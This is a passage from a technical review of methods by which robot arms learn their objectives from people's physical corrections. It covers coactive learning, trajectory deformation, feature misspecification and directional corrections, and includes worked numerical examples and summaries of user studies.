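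In the left-right example, we could set the rewards for going left, being at B and being at C to zero. We would then infer from the demonstrations that going right has a reward of −1. These rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly, but they still favour going left after the road has become a dead end. Setting the reward at B to 4 instead would recover the true reward of 3 for going right, but we can't determine from the demonstrations that the reward at B should be 4.

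Once the average rewards are fixed, the remaining problem is statistical. If we estimate the reward first and then plan with it, errors from the original environment carry directly into the new one. Hao and colleagues show that solving both problems together removes the largest effect of one kind of error, and their tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Neither approach can test the choice of average rewards, because every choice fits the original demonstrations equally well.

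## How a correction becomes an update to the objective

A wrong reward may go unnoticed until a robot acts on it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug over a table, and the person next to it thinks the mug is too high. The person can push the arm down. The push is evidence about what the person wants, and it comes just when the robot's current objective has produced the wrong behaviour.

Pushing an arm is also easier than demonstrating a whole motion with it. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, point out that a demonstrator has to control the entire arm's configuration at every moment, as well as the hand's position. An arm with seven joints can hold a mug in one place with its elbow in many positions. They compare the problem to web search, where users can't easily name the best page for a query but can easily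 click on one that is better than the top result.

### Coactive learning

In *coactive learning*, which Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims developed, a system proposes an answer and the user responds with a somewhat better one. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied it to robot arms. The robot samples many trajectories for a task, scores each one as a weighted sum of its features, and proposes the one with the highest score. If the user supplies an improved trajectory, the weights w change as follows:

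new w = old w + features of the improved trajectory − features of the proposed trajectory

The user can pick a better trajectory from a ranked list on a touch screen. On some robots the user can also take hold of the arm, which becomes almost weightless, and move one *waypoint*, a point that the planned path goes through. On others, the user drags the waypoint in a simulator.

The improved trajectory need not be optimal. Suppose the robot's proposal is worth 4 to the user and the best possible trajectory is worth 10. If corrections close at least a fraction α of this gap on average, with α = 1/3, the improved trajectory has to be worth at least 6 on average. Jain and colleagues proved that the robot's average shortfall from the best trajectory over T rounds is then at most

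2C‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where w* is the user's true list of weights and C is the greatest possible length of the feature list. Halving α therefore means that the same guarantee takes four times as many rounds. If the corrections do not reach the fraction α on average, the bound gains an extra term, which need not shrink with time.

The proof compares the growth of the dot product of w and w* with the growth of the length of w. Each correction increases the dot product by exactly the amount the user gained from it. The length of w grows slowly because the robot proposed the trajectory that scored highest under the current w, so the change in w never has a positive dot product with w. After T rounds the length is at most 2C√T, which limits the total gain to 2C‖w*‖√T. The average gain per round therefore falls towards zero, and so does the shortfall.

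Jain and colleagues tested coactive learning on 35 household tasks and 16 supermarket checkout tasks. Experts had rated the available trajectories from 1 to 5, and the robot's score was the rating of its top choice divided by the best rating available. Over 20 rounds, coactive learning averaged 0.85 on the household tasks and 0.89 at the checkout. A version of maximum margin planning that treated every correction as an optimal demonstration averaged 0.54 and 0.45, because it accumulated examples that contradicted each other.

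They also had seven people train real robots. On average, each person needed about three choices from the ranked list and two waypoint corrections per task. The five who trained the checkout robot took 5.5 minutes per task.

### Learning while the robot is moving

Coactive learning improves the robot's next proposal, but Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, wanted a push to change the rest of the motion under way. Robots that work near people commonly use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if springs tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go, so a person who wants the mug lower has to keep pushing until the task is over.

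Let x be the positions and speeds of the joints, u_r the torques that the robot applies and u_h the torques from the person's push. The reward at each step is

θ · φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

where λ is the price of the person's effort. The person knows θ but the robot does not. Bajcsy and colleagues treat θ as a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, one in which the agent has to act without seeing the whole state. The person's pushes are observations that carry information about θ. Their probability is

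P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ

Here Q is the total reward if the two torques act together now and the robot behaves optimally for θ afterwards. A downward push is more likely if θ favours a low mug, so Bayes' rule shifts the robot's estimate towards those values of θ.

The exact calculation is too slow to do while a person is pushing the arm, because finding Q requires solving the whole task again for every candidate θ. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes in full the approximations that make it fast enough.

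They begin by assuming that the robot will learn the true θ at the next time step. This separates estimating θ from acting, but it means that the robot never acts to find out more about θ. They also keep a single best estimate, θ̂, instead of a probability for every θ. Finally, they replace policies with trajectories. Each trajectory ξ has feature counts Φ(ξ). The robot plans the trajectory ξ_r with the highest θ̂ · Φ(ξ) and follows it with impedance control.

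A push lasts only a moment, but θ̂ · Φ(ξ) scores a whole trajectory. Losey and colleagues therefore convert each push into an *intended trajectory*, the complete trajectory that the person supposedly wanted.

### From a push to an intended trajectory

The conversion uses *trajectory deformation*, which spreads the push smoothly over the neighbouring points of the plan:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U

The list U contains the push u_h at the current time step and zeros elsewhere. The number μ sets the size of the deformation, and the matrix A sets its shape. If A were the identity matrix, only the pushed point would move, leaving a sudden jump in the path. Losey and colleagues used a matrix based on velocity, which links each point to the ones before and after it. The displacement shrinks linearly from the pushed point to zero at the start and end of the path. The 2017 experiments used a matrix based on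 acceleration, which gives a different curve.

The probability of a push then becomes the probability of the intended trajectory:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / ∫ exp(θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ

This is the maximum-entropy formula for whole paths with a penalty for departing from the robot's plan, which takes the place of the person's effort. Losey and colleagues approximate the integral with a second-order expansion, as Levine and Koltun had done, but they expand around the robot's plan instead of a demonstration. The result is

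P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ≈ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − θ · Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

This expression omits the slope and curvature terms of the reward at ξ_r, which Levine and Koltun's formula includes. The slope is zero if ξ_r is optimal, but the robot planned ξ_r to be optimal for its current estimate θ̂, and a different trajectory is usually better for other values of θ. The approximation therefore treats the robot's plan as optimal for every θ, even though the person is pushing because the plan is wrong.

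Without those terms, the logarithm of the probability is a straight-line function of θ and has no maximum. Losey and colleagues add a prior, a bell curve centred on the robot's initial estimate, with variance α. The best estimate now exists, and the robot can reach it by making one small change after each push:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The penalty for departing from the plan drops out because it does not contain θ. The update has the same form as the maximum-entropy gradient, but uses one deformed trajectory in place of the demonstrations and one planned trajectory in place of the average over all paths. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that it would be the coactive learning update if the deformation moved only one waypoint, and that it is close to the update in maximum margin planning.

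### One push, worked through

Suppose the arm carries a mug between two shelves, both 0.5 metres above a table, and its plan has three waypoints in between. The robot's reward has a fixed penalty equal to the sum of the squared changes in height from one point to the next. The reward also includes total height multiplied by a weight. This weight starts at zero, so the robot plans a level path.

The person pushes the middle waypoint down by 0.2 metres. With three waypoints, the velocity-based matrix A has 2 on its diagonal and −1 next to it, and the middle column of its inverse is (½, 1, ½). Each neighbour therefore moves down by 0.1 metres.

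| | First waypoint | Middle waypoint | Last waypoint | Total height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Intended trajectory | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| New plan | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The total height falls by 0.4. If α is 0.5, the weight on height changes from 0 to −0.2. The robot then finds the best path for the new weight, shown in the last row of the table. The new plan is lower than the intended trajectory at the outer waypoints because the weight applies to the whole path. The weight would also apply if the arm later crossed a second table.

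The size of the update depends on the assumed shape of the deformation and the location of the push. If only the middle waypoint had moved, the total height would have fallen by 0.2 and the weight would have changed half as much. The same force on the first waypoint would have lowered the three waypoints by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.3.

The choice of α matters even more. For this simple reward we can calculate the integral exactly. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the plan, the most probable weight is −0.16, at which the average path has the same total height as the intended trajectory. Under the approximation, −2 fits the push better than −0.2, and −20 fits better still, so only the prior keeps the weight small. The person can make up for a poor α by pushing down again if the mug is still too high, or up if it is now too low.

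The robot replans after every update. In Losey and colleagues' method, it always replans from the start of the task instead of from the arm's current position. If the new plan started where the person had pushed the arm, the arm would stop resisting, and the person could no longer feel the robot's planned path.

A long push can produce several updates, and the derivation treats each one as independent evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* criticises this assumption, because people often need several connected corrections to convey what they want.

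 That 2021 paper extends the method to corrections that depend on one another.

### Trials with a robot arm

Losey and colleagues first checked the approximations in a simulation of a point moving in a plane, with only two possible values of θ. This problem was small enough to run the fuller calculation, which keeps a probability for each value of θ and plans with both. When the simulated person pushed as the model assumes, the fuller calculation had a normalised regret (shortfall in reward) of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the fast method. The gap might be larger for a real arm, where nobody can run the fuller calculation.

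They also compared the method with a robot that adopted each deformed trajectory as its new plan without changing its objective. The person wanted the robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The learning robot did so on its own after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and effort because each push changed only part of the path.

Bajcsy and colleagues reported the first user study in 2017. Ten people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. The researchers chose the correct objective themselves and showed each participant the desired motion beforehand. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control.

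Learning reduced the participants' total effort, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the resulting motion (p < 0.0001 for each). The participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, with higher numbers better.

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort from me | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
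| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". This is a natural result of replanning, since a push at one point can change the path everywhere else.

The study's conditions favoured the method. Only one weight was wrong in each task, the robot already had the relevant feature, and all the participants had technical backgrounds. The comparison robot could not learn, so the results show that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but not that this update is better than other learning methods.

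### Updating one feature at a time

When the objective has several features, a push can change one that the person did not mean to change. Someone who pushes a cup towards the table may also tilt it, and the update would then lower the weight on keeping the cup upright. The person has to notice this and correct it with another push.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that the person means to change only one feature at each moment. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight would alter its best path, then choose the weight whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long, so the robot instead puts all the features on a common scale and updates the weight of the one that changed most. If a push lowers the total height by 0.4 and changes the tilt by 0.1, only the weight on height changes. The person can still correct the tilt with a later push. But if the accidental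 tilt is larger than the intended change in height, the robot updates only the weight on tilt.

In simulation, the two rules performed identically when the person pushed perfectly. When the simulated person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by mistake, the person had to correct the robot at an average of 3.56 time steps with the one-feature rule and 5.24 with the rule that changed every weight at once.

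Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task only the weight on height was wrong, and in the other the weights on height and cup angle were both wrong.

When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule brought the final weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height weight was wrong, the rule better preserved the correct cup-angle weight but learned the height weight significantly less well. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned.

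Despite these improvements, the time participants spent pushing the robot and the force they used did not differ significantly between the rules, and neither did their ratings of how successfully they had taught it. Losey and colleagues had also told participants how each rule worked, which ordinary users might not know.

### Pushes that no available objective explains

A robot cannot choose the right feature if it lacks the one the person cares about. Suppose the robot's only adjustable weight is on height, and a person twists the arm to hold a cup upright. If the twist also lowers the cup, the robot infers that the person wants it lower. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports that a robot in this situation learned false height preferences and moved back and forth as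 the person tried to correct them.

Bobu and colleagues estimate how well any available objective could explain a push, and the robot learns less when none explains it well. They do this with β, the measure of rationality in the Boltzmann formula. Other methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it from each push. A low β can mean that the person pushed carelessly or that they wanted something the robot's features do not describe.

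The estimate depends on how efficient the push was. The robot calculates u*, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of torques in a push. For example, suppose that only the downward part of a push affects the height. If someone pushes with one unit of force downwards and three sideways, the squared size of the push is 10, but a push of size 1 would have lowered the arm just as much. The difference is 9. If the sideways part is only 0.3, the difference is 0.09 and β̂ is 100 times larger. The second push looks like an attempt to lower the cup, while the first probably had some other purpose.

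To find out which values of β̂ count as low, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to make corrections for stated purposes. They could then calculate β̂ with and without the relevant feature. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it did not. From these data, the robot can estimate the probability p that its features explain a new push. The update becomes

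new θ̂ = old θ̂ + αp(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

If p is 1, this is the original update, and if p is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. In the mug example, a p of 0.1 would change the weight on height by −0.02 instead of −0.2. The value of p also depends on how well the new weights fit the push, so the computer has to solve for p and θ̂ together.

Bobu and colleagues compared the two updates with another 12 people, in four tasks where the cup was either too high or at the wrong angle. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that the person had to correct, the new update led to significantly less regret (p = 0.001). In the other two, its extra caution made no measurable difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new update, but they did not think that the robot completed the task or understood them any better. The new update prevents harm by ignoring a misleading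 push, but it does not teach the robot to hold the cup upright.

The method can also assign high confidence to the wrong objective. Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to complete demonstrations, and asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, but it had one for distance from a laptop, and some of the paths also stayed well away from the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. Paths that avoided the person but passed near the laptop gave low confidence, so more varied evidence can expose the mistake. A robot with many features will need more of this evidence, because some combination of its features can explain almost any single push.

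A low β̂ can result from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how people choose their actions, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. When they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path under that feature lowered the cup to the table immediately. Although the robot had the right feature, it could not clearly identify the objective from single demonstrations, only from all 12 together.

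Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use unexplained pushes to improve the features themselves. They distinguish a missing feature from one that the robot has learned but that fails in a new setting. For example, a robot may have learned to avoid a laptop that always had a vase on it. When someone moves the laptop, the robot cannot tell whether the area to avoid should move with the laptop or stay with the vase. The method uses corrections made near the objects to work out which one the feature depends on, then generates extra training examples with that object in other positions. If the feature is missing, the robot asks the person for new data about it. They tested this on a simulated seven-jointed arm.

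Corrections can also supplement demonstrations. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) notes that earlier methods for combining several kinds of feedback needed either prior information about the possible tasks or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Either requirement is hard to meet when a person is standing next to the robot, teaching it something new.

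## Why correction methods compare whole trajectories

A push on a robot arm lasts only a moment, but the usual update compares two complete motions. The documented reason is computing speed. Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues both began with a model of single pushes, but it was too slow to compute while a person was holding the arm, so they replaced it with a model of trajectories. The additive reward, the maximum-entropy formula, the robot's planner and the delayed effects of actions also favour whole trajectories. Neither paper gives these as reasons for the change, so how much they mattered is open to interpretation.

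### An additive reward

If a person prefers the intended trajectory ξ_h to the robot's plan ξ_r, we learn that θ · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)) is positive. The evidence about θ is the difference between the two trajectories' feature counts, and the obvious way to compute it is to add up the features along each trajectory and subtract the robot's totals from the person's.

But when the reward is a sum over steps, any steps that the two trajectories share cancel out. If only the mug's middle waypoint moves down by 0.2 metres, the total height falls by 0.2 metres, which we can calculate from that waypoint alone. The additive reward is also why the update uses feature counts. We would need the complete path for a feature that is not a sum, such as the greatest height the mug reaches.

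### The probability formula

The maximum-entropy formula takes complete trajectories as input, but the soft Bellman recursion expresses the same model one action at a time. A correction method based on the formula can therefore model either whole trajectories or single pushes.

Avoiding label bias was the original reason for comparing whole paths, but it is a weaker reason when learning from corrections. A driver makes all the later choices on a route, so the number of ways to continue affects how likely the first turn is. After a person pushes a robot, the robot makes the later choices and tries to follow the best plan it can find. Losey and colleagues therefore had good reason to score a push by its Q-value, which assumes optimal behaviour afterwards, and their derivation does not involve label bias.

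They cite Ziebart and colleagues for the exponential form of the probability of a single push, but the change to trajectories comes later in the argument and has a different justification.

### The robot's planner

The robot has to plan a motion from start to goal to do the task, so it already has one of the two trajectories being compared. Losey and colleagues had the robot replan the full motion each time so that the person could feel the plan through the arm's resistance, not to help infer θ.

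The trajectory that a correction method compares depends on the robot's planner. Under model predictive control, the robot plans only the next few steps. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use corrections to teach a robot that plans this way, so a trajectory that spans the full planning horizon need not cover the whole task.

The planner also supplies only the robot's trajectory for the comparison. A demonstration covers a whole trajectory, but someone who pushes the robot's arm once shows nothing about the rest of the motion. Xie and colleagues note that corrections can be sparse in time, and that many methods therefore use trajectory deformation to turn them into a continuous trajectory. They cite seven papers that do this.

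### Later consequences

Lowering a mug may be sensible over a bare table but a mistake just before the mug reaches a tall vase. Whether a corrective push was good depends on what happens afterwards, so judging it seems to require the rest of the trajectory.

Q-values also account for what happens after a push, and do so better than trajectory deformation. The Q-value of a push is calculated as if the robot responds with the best motion available, such as lifting the mug over the vase. Trajectory deformation spreads the push along the trajectory by a fixed geometric rule that doesn't account for obstacles, so the intended trajectory may run into the vase.

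*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* mentions a simpler way to fill in the rest of the motion. The robot adds the push to its own action at that step and keeps its remaining planned actions, and the dynamics determine the resulting path. This needs no smoothing rule, but the path may not reach the goal. If each action in the mug example is a change in height, a downward push of 0.2 metres at the middle waypoint also lowers every later waypoint by 0.2 metres, and the mug arrives below the shelf. Deformation avoids this by keeping both ends of the path fixed.

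### Speed

The robot would have to repeat the Q-value calculation for every candidate θ, and Losey and colleagues wanted an answer within milliseconds or seconds. They cite a 2017 solver that could not find exact solutions within one second for a toy problem with four state variables. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, plus the unknown weights.

Working with whole trajectories avoids computing the value of every state. The robot runs a trajectory optimiser, which improves one motion step by step. The update then requires only the feature counts of two motions.

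Earlier work on *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a robot control a motion together, supports this explanation. Those robots inferred a person's goal from the person's inputs during the task. Bajcsy and colleagues say the robots could do this because they moved through free space and only the goal was unknown. With general objectives, the probability of a person's input has no simple formula and is difficult to compute.

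The researchers gave up Q-values for speed, but that does not explain why the trajectories had to be so long, since comparing shorter stretches of motion would be even faster.

### Inheritance or convenience

Researchers seem to have started comparing trajectories for convenience, while existing methods had more influence on how they used them. Bajcsy and colleagues describe their solution as an adaptation of methods for learning from demonstrations. They write that they chose the approximation "closest to the existing literature" and that better ones may exist. Four years later, Losey and colleagues gave a similar explanation and added that better hardware might make some of the approximations unnecessary.

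The deformation rule comes from robot control. Losey and O'Malley (2017) designed it in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* so that people could reshape a robot's path by pushing the robot, without the robot learning any objective. The rule changes only a segment of the path, starting at the push and lasting for a time the designer chooses. It assumes that the person would keep pushing with the same force throughout the segment. It then balances moving the path in the direction of the force against keeping the change smooth, as measured by *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Losey and O'Malley chose jerk because people's reaching movements keep it low.

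Both of them also co-wrote the later papers on learning from pushes, which treated the deformed path as evidence about what the person wanted. The deformation rule was designed to produce a comfortable motion, and its derivation doesn't show that people have this particular path in mind when they push.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, a later paper that shares an author with both lines of work, also maps each correction to a preferred trajectory. It describes this step as "in line with prior work" and gives no new argument for it, which is the clearest sign that the step came from earlier research.

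### How much evidence one push provides

Suppose someone pushes the middle waypoint of a path down by one unit. With three waypoints between the fixed ends, the velocity-based rule lowers them by ½, 1 and ½, so their total height falls by 2. With seven waypoints, the same one-unit push lowers them by ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, so the total falls by 4.

The total change also depends on the smoothing rule, as the table shows for the same push under three rules. The acceleration-based rule used here keeps changes in velocity small and fixes only the positions of the two endpoints.

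| Smoothing rule | Three waypoints | Seven waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the pushed waypoint moves) | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity-based | 2 | 4 |
| Acceleration-based | 2.3 | 4.9 |

If the robot divides the same motion into smaller steps, the path has more waypoints, and its feature total grows only because there are more terms to add. Multiplying each step's features by its duration removes the increase. Losey and colleagues scaled the feature counts in their first user study to lie between 0 and 1, which has a similar effect.

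The problem gets worse when a longer task adds waypoints to the path. In the earlier mug example, with three waypoints and α at 0.5, a push of 0.2 metres changed the weight on height to −0.2, and the new plan passed exactly through the point the person had pushed the mug to. With seven waypoints and the same reward for each step, the same push reduces the total height by 0.8, and the weight becomes −0.4.

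A longer path gives the mug more time to go down and come back up, so even a small weight on height lowers the middle of the path a long way. A weight of −0.05 would be enough to lower the middle waypoint by 0.2 metres. The update is eight times too strong, and the new plan would put the mug 1.1 metres below the table surface. The designer could prevent this by reducing α from 0.5 to about 0.06, but a task of a different length would need a different value. Scaling the feature counts reduces this dependence on length but doesn't remove it.

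Most of the evidence also comes from motion the person never showed. With seven waypoints and the velocity-based rule, the pushed waypoint contributes only 1 of the 4 units. The three later waypoints contribute 1.5, and the three earlier ones contribute another 1.5, even though the arm has already passed them without being pushed. Losey and O'Malley's original rule would not have changed those earlier waypoints.

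### Other costs of an intended trajectory

The designer has to choose the size and shape of the deformation, and users can't easily know what the designer chose. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2019) treat extending one changed waypoint to the rest of the path as a separate problem. They show that the choice of smoothing rule affects both the trajectory the robot infers and the cost it learns. Bajcsy and colleagues had suggested that robots might learn the smoothing rule itself.

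Corrections can also overshoot. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, point out that methods of this kind assume the corrected motion is better than the original. This assumption is harder for a person to satisfy when the robot is already close to the desired motion. Suppose the cost is the square of the mug's distance from its ideal height. If the mug is 20 centimetres too high, lowering it by anything less than 40 centimetres reduces the cost, but if it is only one centimetre too high, lowering it by more than two increases the cost.

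Jin and colleagues saw this in a simulation of a pendulum swinging upright. With simulated corrections of size 0.00125, the learned motion approached the desired one but then became much worse after about 30 corrections. Corrections of size 0.001 did not cause this decline, and corrections of size 0.0008 made learning slow. With the two larger sizes, the learned weights also settled on wrong values that produced nearly the right motion.

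They then asked 17 people to use a keyboard to correct a simulated robot arm and four-rotor drone. One method built an intended trajectory from each correction, and holding a key down for longer made the correction larger. The other, which Jin and colleagues had developed, used only the direction of the correction.

| | Intended trajectory | Direction only |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm: successful rounds | 80% | 97.65% |
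| Robot arm: corrections per success | 11.21 | 3.66 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 82% | 94% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per success | 12.20 | 3.27 |

The differences are large, but comparing whole trajectories may not have caused them. The two methods also updated the weights by different rules, and choosing a force by timing a key press may be harder than pushing a real arm. The direction-only method still calculates how a correction would affect the cost of the full motion, which lasted 50 steps in both games. The study is better evidence against relying on the size of a correction than against using a long horizon.

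The intended trajectory inferred from a correction can also include effects the person didn't intend. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. The person can push only one arm at a time, and pushing it away from an obstacle brings it closer to the other arm. If the robot interprets this push in isolation, it wrongly infers that the person wants to squeeze the bag. Deforming the trajectory makes the mistake worse by bringing the arms closer together along more of the path.

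Finally, deformation is poorly suited to learning preferences about timing. It changes where the arm should be at each step, and Losey and O'Malley assumed that the overall timing was already correct. Bajcsy et al. and Losey et al. both say that learning such preferences would require either another way to infer the intended trajectory or a return to policies.

### Changing behaviour later in the task

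The usual defence of these methods is that one push can improve the rest of the task. Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot whose straight path takes it too close to two obstacles. When a person pushes it away from the first, the robot updates its weights and replans, and its new path stays further from both.

This strongly supports learning an objective, but a robot can get much of the same benefit without an intended trajectory. Suppose the robot carrying the mug past three waypoints counts only the change at the pushed waypoint. The total height falls by 0.2, and with α at 0.5 the weight on height becomes −0.1. The new weight applies at every step, so when the robot replans, it lowers all three waypoints, by 0.075, 0.1 and 0.075 metres.

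Comparing whole trajectories has a clearer advantage when a person pushes early to prevent a later problem. Suppose a path has seven waypoints, the fifth and sixth are above a laptop, and the feature is the number of waypoints above the laptop. The person pushes the arm 20 centimetres sideways at the fourth waypoint. That waypoint was never above the laptop, so comparing it alone shows no change in the feature. The velocity-based rule also moves the fifth waypoint by 15 centimetres and the sixth by 10. If the edge of the laptop is 8 centimetres from the original path, both waypoints clear it and the count falls from 2 to 0. If the edge is 12 centimetres away, the sixth waypoint is still above the laptop and the count falls only to 1, so the robot learns half as much from the same push.

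## Learning from parts of a trajectory

A person may push a robot early to prevent a problem several steps later. A method that uses only a short stretch of motion therefore needs to account for what comes next. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) presented a way to do this for demonstrations, and Jin later adapted it to corrections.

### Inferring weights from a segment

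The gradient method for recorded trajectories uses one equation for each control, and each equation includes every later position. If the recording stops early, the terms for the unrecorded positions are missing. Jin and colleagues replace them with one unknown for each state variable, the *costate*, which measures how fast the cost of the unseen remainder would rise as that variable increased at the end of the segment.

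Suppose again that each control is added to x, and that the cost is q times the sum of the squared positions plus r times the sum of the squared controls. If q = r, the best three pushes from x = 13 are −8, −3 and −1, which take x to 5, 2 and 1. An observer sees only the first two pushes. With λ for the costate, and after dividing by 2, the equations are

q(5 + 2) − 8r + λ = 0

q(2) − 3r + λ = 0

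Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5q = 5r, so q = r, which is correct. An observer who left out λ would get q/r = 1.14 from the first push and 1.5 from the second.

The coefficients in these equations form the *recovery matrix*. It has a row for each observed control and a column for each unknown:

| q | r | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −8 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |

The segment determines the weights, apart from their scale, if the rank of this matrix (its number of independent rows) equals the number of features plus the number of state variables minus one. Here the required rank is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the matrix has this rank because its two rows are independent.

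This gives a minimum observation length. Each time step adds as many rows as there are controls, so the segment needs at least

(features + state variables − 1) / controls

steps, rounded up. For an arm with 14 state variables, seven torques and five features, the minimum is three steps. An uninformative segment needs more. If the arm is resting at its target, for example, new steps may add no independent rows.

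Under a mild condition on the dynamics, adding a step never lowers the rank. But if two different sets of weights both explain the whole trajectory, no segment is long enough to distinguish them. If the list lacks a feature that the expert cares about, the rank can instead rise until only the all-zero solution is left, which is a sign that the list is incomplete.

Noisy equations almost never have an exact solution, so their exact rank is useless. Jin and colleagues instead compare how closely the best solution and the next best independent one satisfy the equations. They keep adding steps from the trajectory until the next best solution's error is much larger than the best one's, typically by a factor of 100.

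The first test of the method used a simulated linear system with three unknown weights and a 100-step trajectory. The method found the right weights from a segment of about 20 steps, wherever the segment began. A standard method based on the KKT conditions needed 25 steps if the segment started at step 1 and 60 if it started at step 3. From later starting points, the standard method converged to wrong weights unless the segment reached the end of the trajectory.

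The other test used a simulated two-jointed arm whose motion took one second, divided into 2,000 steps. In theory, three steps could be enough. At three increasing noise levels, the method needed an average of 65, 101 and 289 steps, and the error in the weights stayed below 0.2 per cent. At the middle noise level, adding four irrelevant features raised the average from 101 steps to 414 and the error to 0.32 per cent.

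These were optimal motions with artificial noise, so they do not show how well the method works on human movement. The costate also doesn't reveal the reasons for what happens later. In the example, λ shows that a higher x would have raised the cost of the rest of the task, but not whether the expert was avoiding an obstacle or aiming for a particular end point.

### Corrections as cuts

Jin and colleagues' later method for directional corrections uses the same matrix. It assumes only that a small change in the direction of the correction would reduce the person's true cost.

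Suppose an arm moves a mug between two shelves of equal height in two steps. The controls u₁ and u₂ are the changes in height, and y₁ and y₂ are the resulting heights relative to the shelves, all in decimetres. The cost is

u₁² + u₂² + θ₁(y₁ + y₂) + θ₂y₂²

where θ₁ is the weight on height and θ₂ is the weight on missing the second shelf. If the robot's current weights are θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 1, its best plan is to lower the mug by one decimetre and then hold it there.

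The person pushes the mug down during the first step. The robot records the correction as (−1, 0), with a zero for every step at which the person did nothing. Lowering u₁ lowers the mug at both steps, so the slope of the cost with respect to u₁ is

2u₁ + 2θ₁ + 2θ₂y₂ = 2(θ₁ − θ₂ − 1)

A downward push reduces the cost only if this slope is positive, so the person's weights must satisfy θ₁ − θ₂ > 1. If the robot began with θ₁ between 0 and 4 and θ₂ between 0 and 2, the correction narrows the possible weights as follows.

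| | θ₁ = 0 | θ₁ = 1 | θ₁ = 2 | θ₁ = 3 | θ₁ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₂ = 2 | removed | removed | removed | on the cut | kept |
| θ₂ = 1 | removed | removed | on the cut (robot's weights) | kept | kept |
| θ₂ = 0 | removed | on the cut | kept | kept | kept |

The cut always passes through the robot's current weights, because the plan is optimal for them and the slope is therefore zero. With more features, the cut is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each correction rules out all the weights on one side of it.

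This needs no intended trajectory or smoothing rule, but it still uses the full plan. The zeros leave the other controls unchanged, and the dynamics then propagate the effect of the push to the end of the plan.

For its next attempt, the robot uses the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. Jin and colleagues use a known result that each cut through this centre removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights. This guarantees a cut of at least half with two weights, but only about 14 per cent with seven. For the accuracy they wanted, they would need at most 55 corrections to learn four weights for a pendulum and 83 to learn five for an arm.

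A small volume does not guarantee that every weight is accurate, because the region can be long and thin. But in the pendulum simulation, the weights converged to the true ones for all three sizes of correction tested. The motion was correct after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20 to converge.

A more serious weakness is that one wrong correction can permanently remove the true weights. The robot can reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before making a cut.

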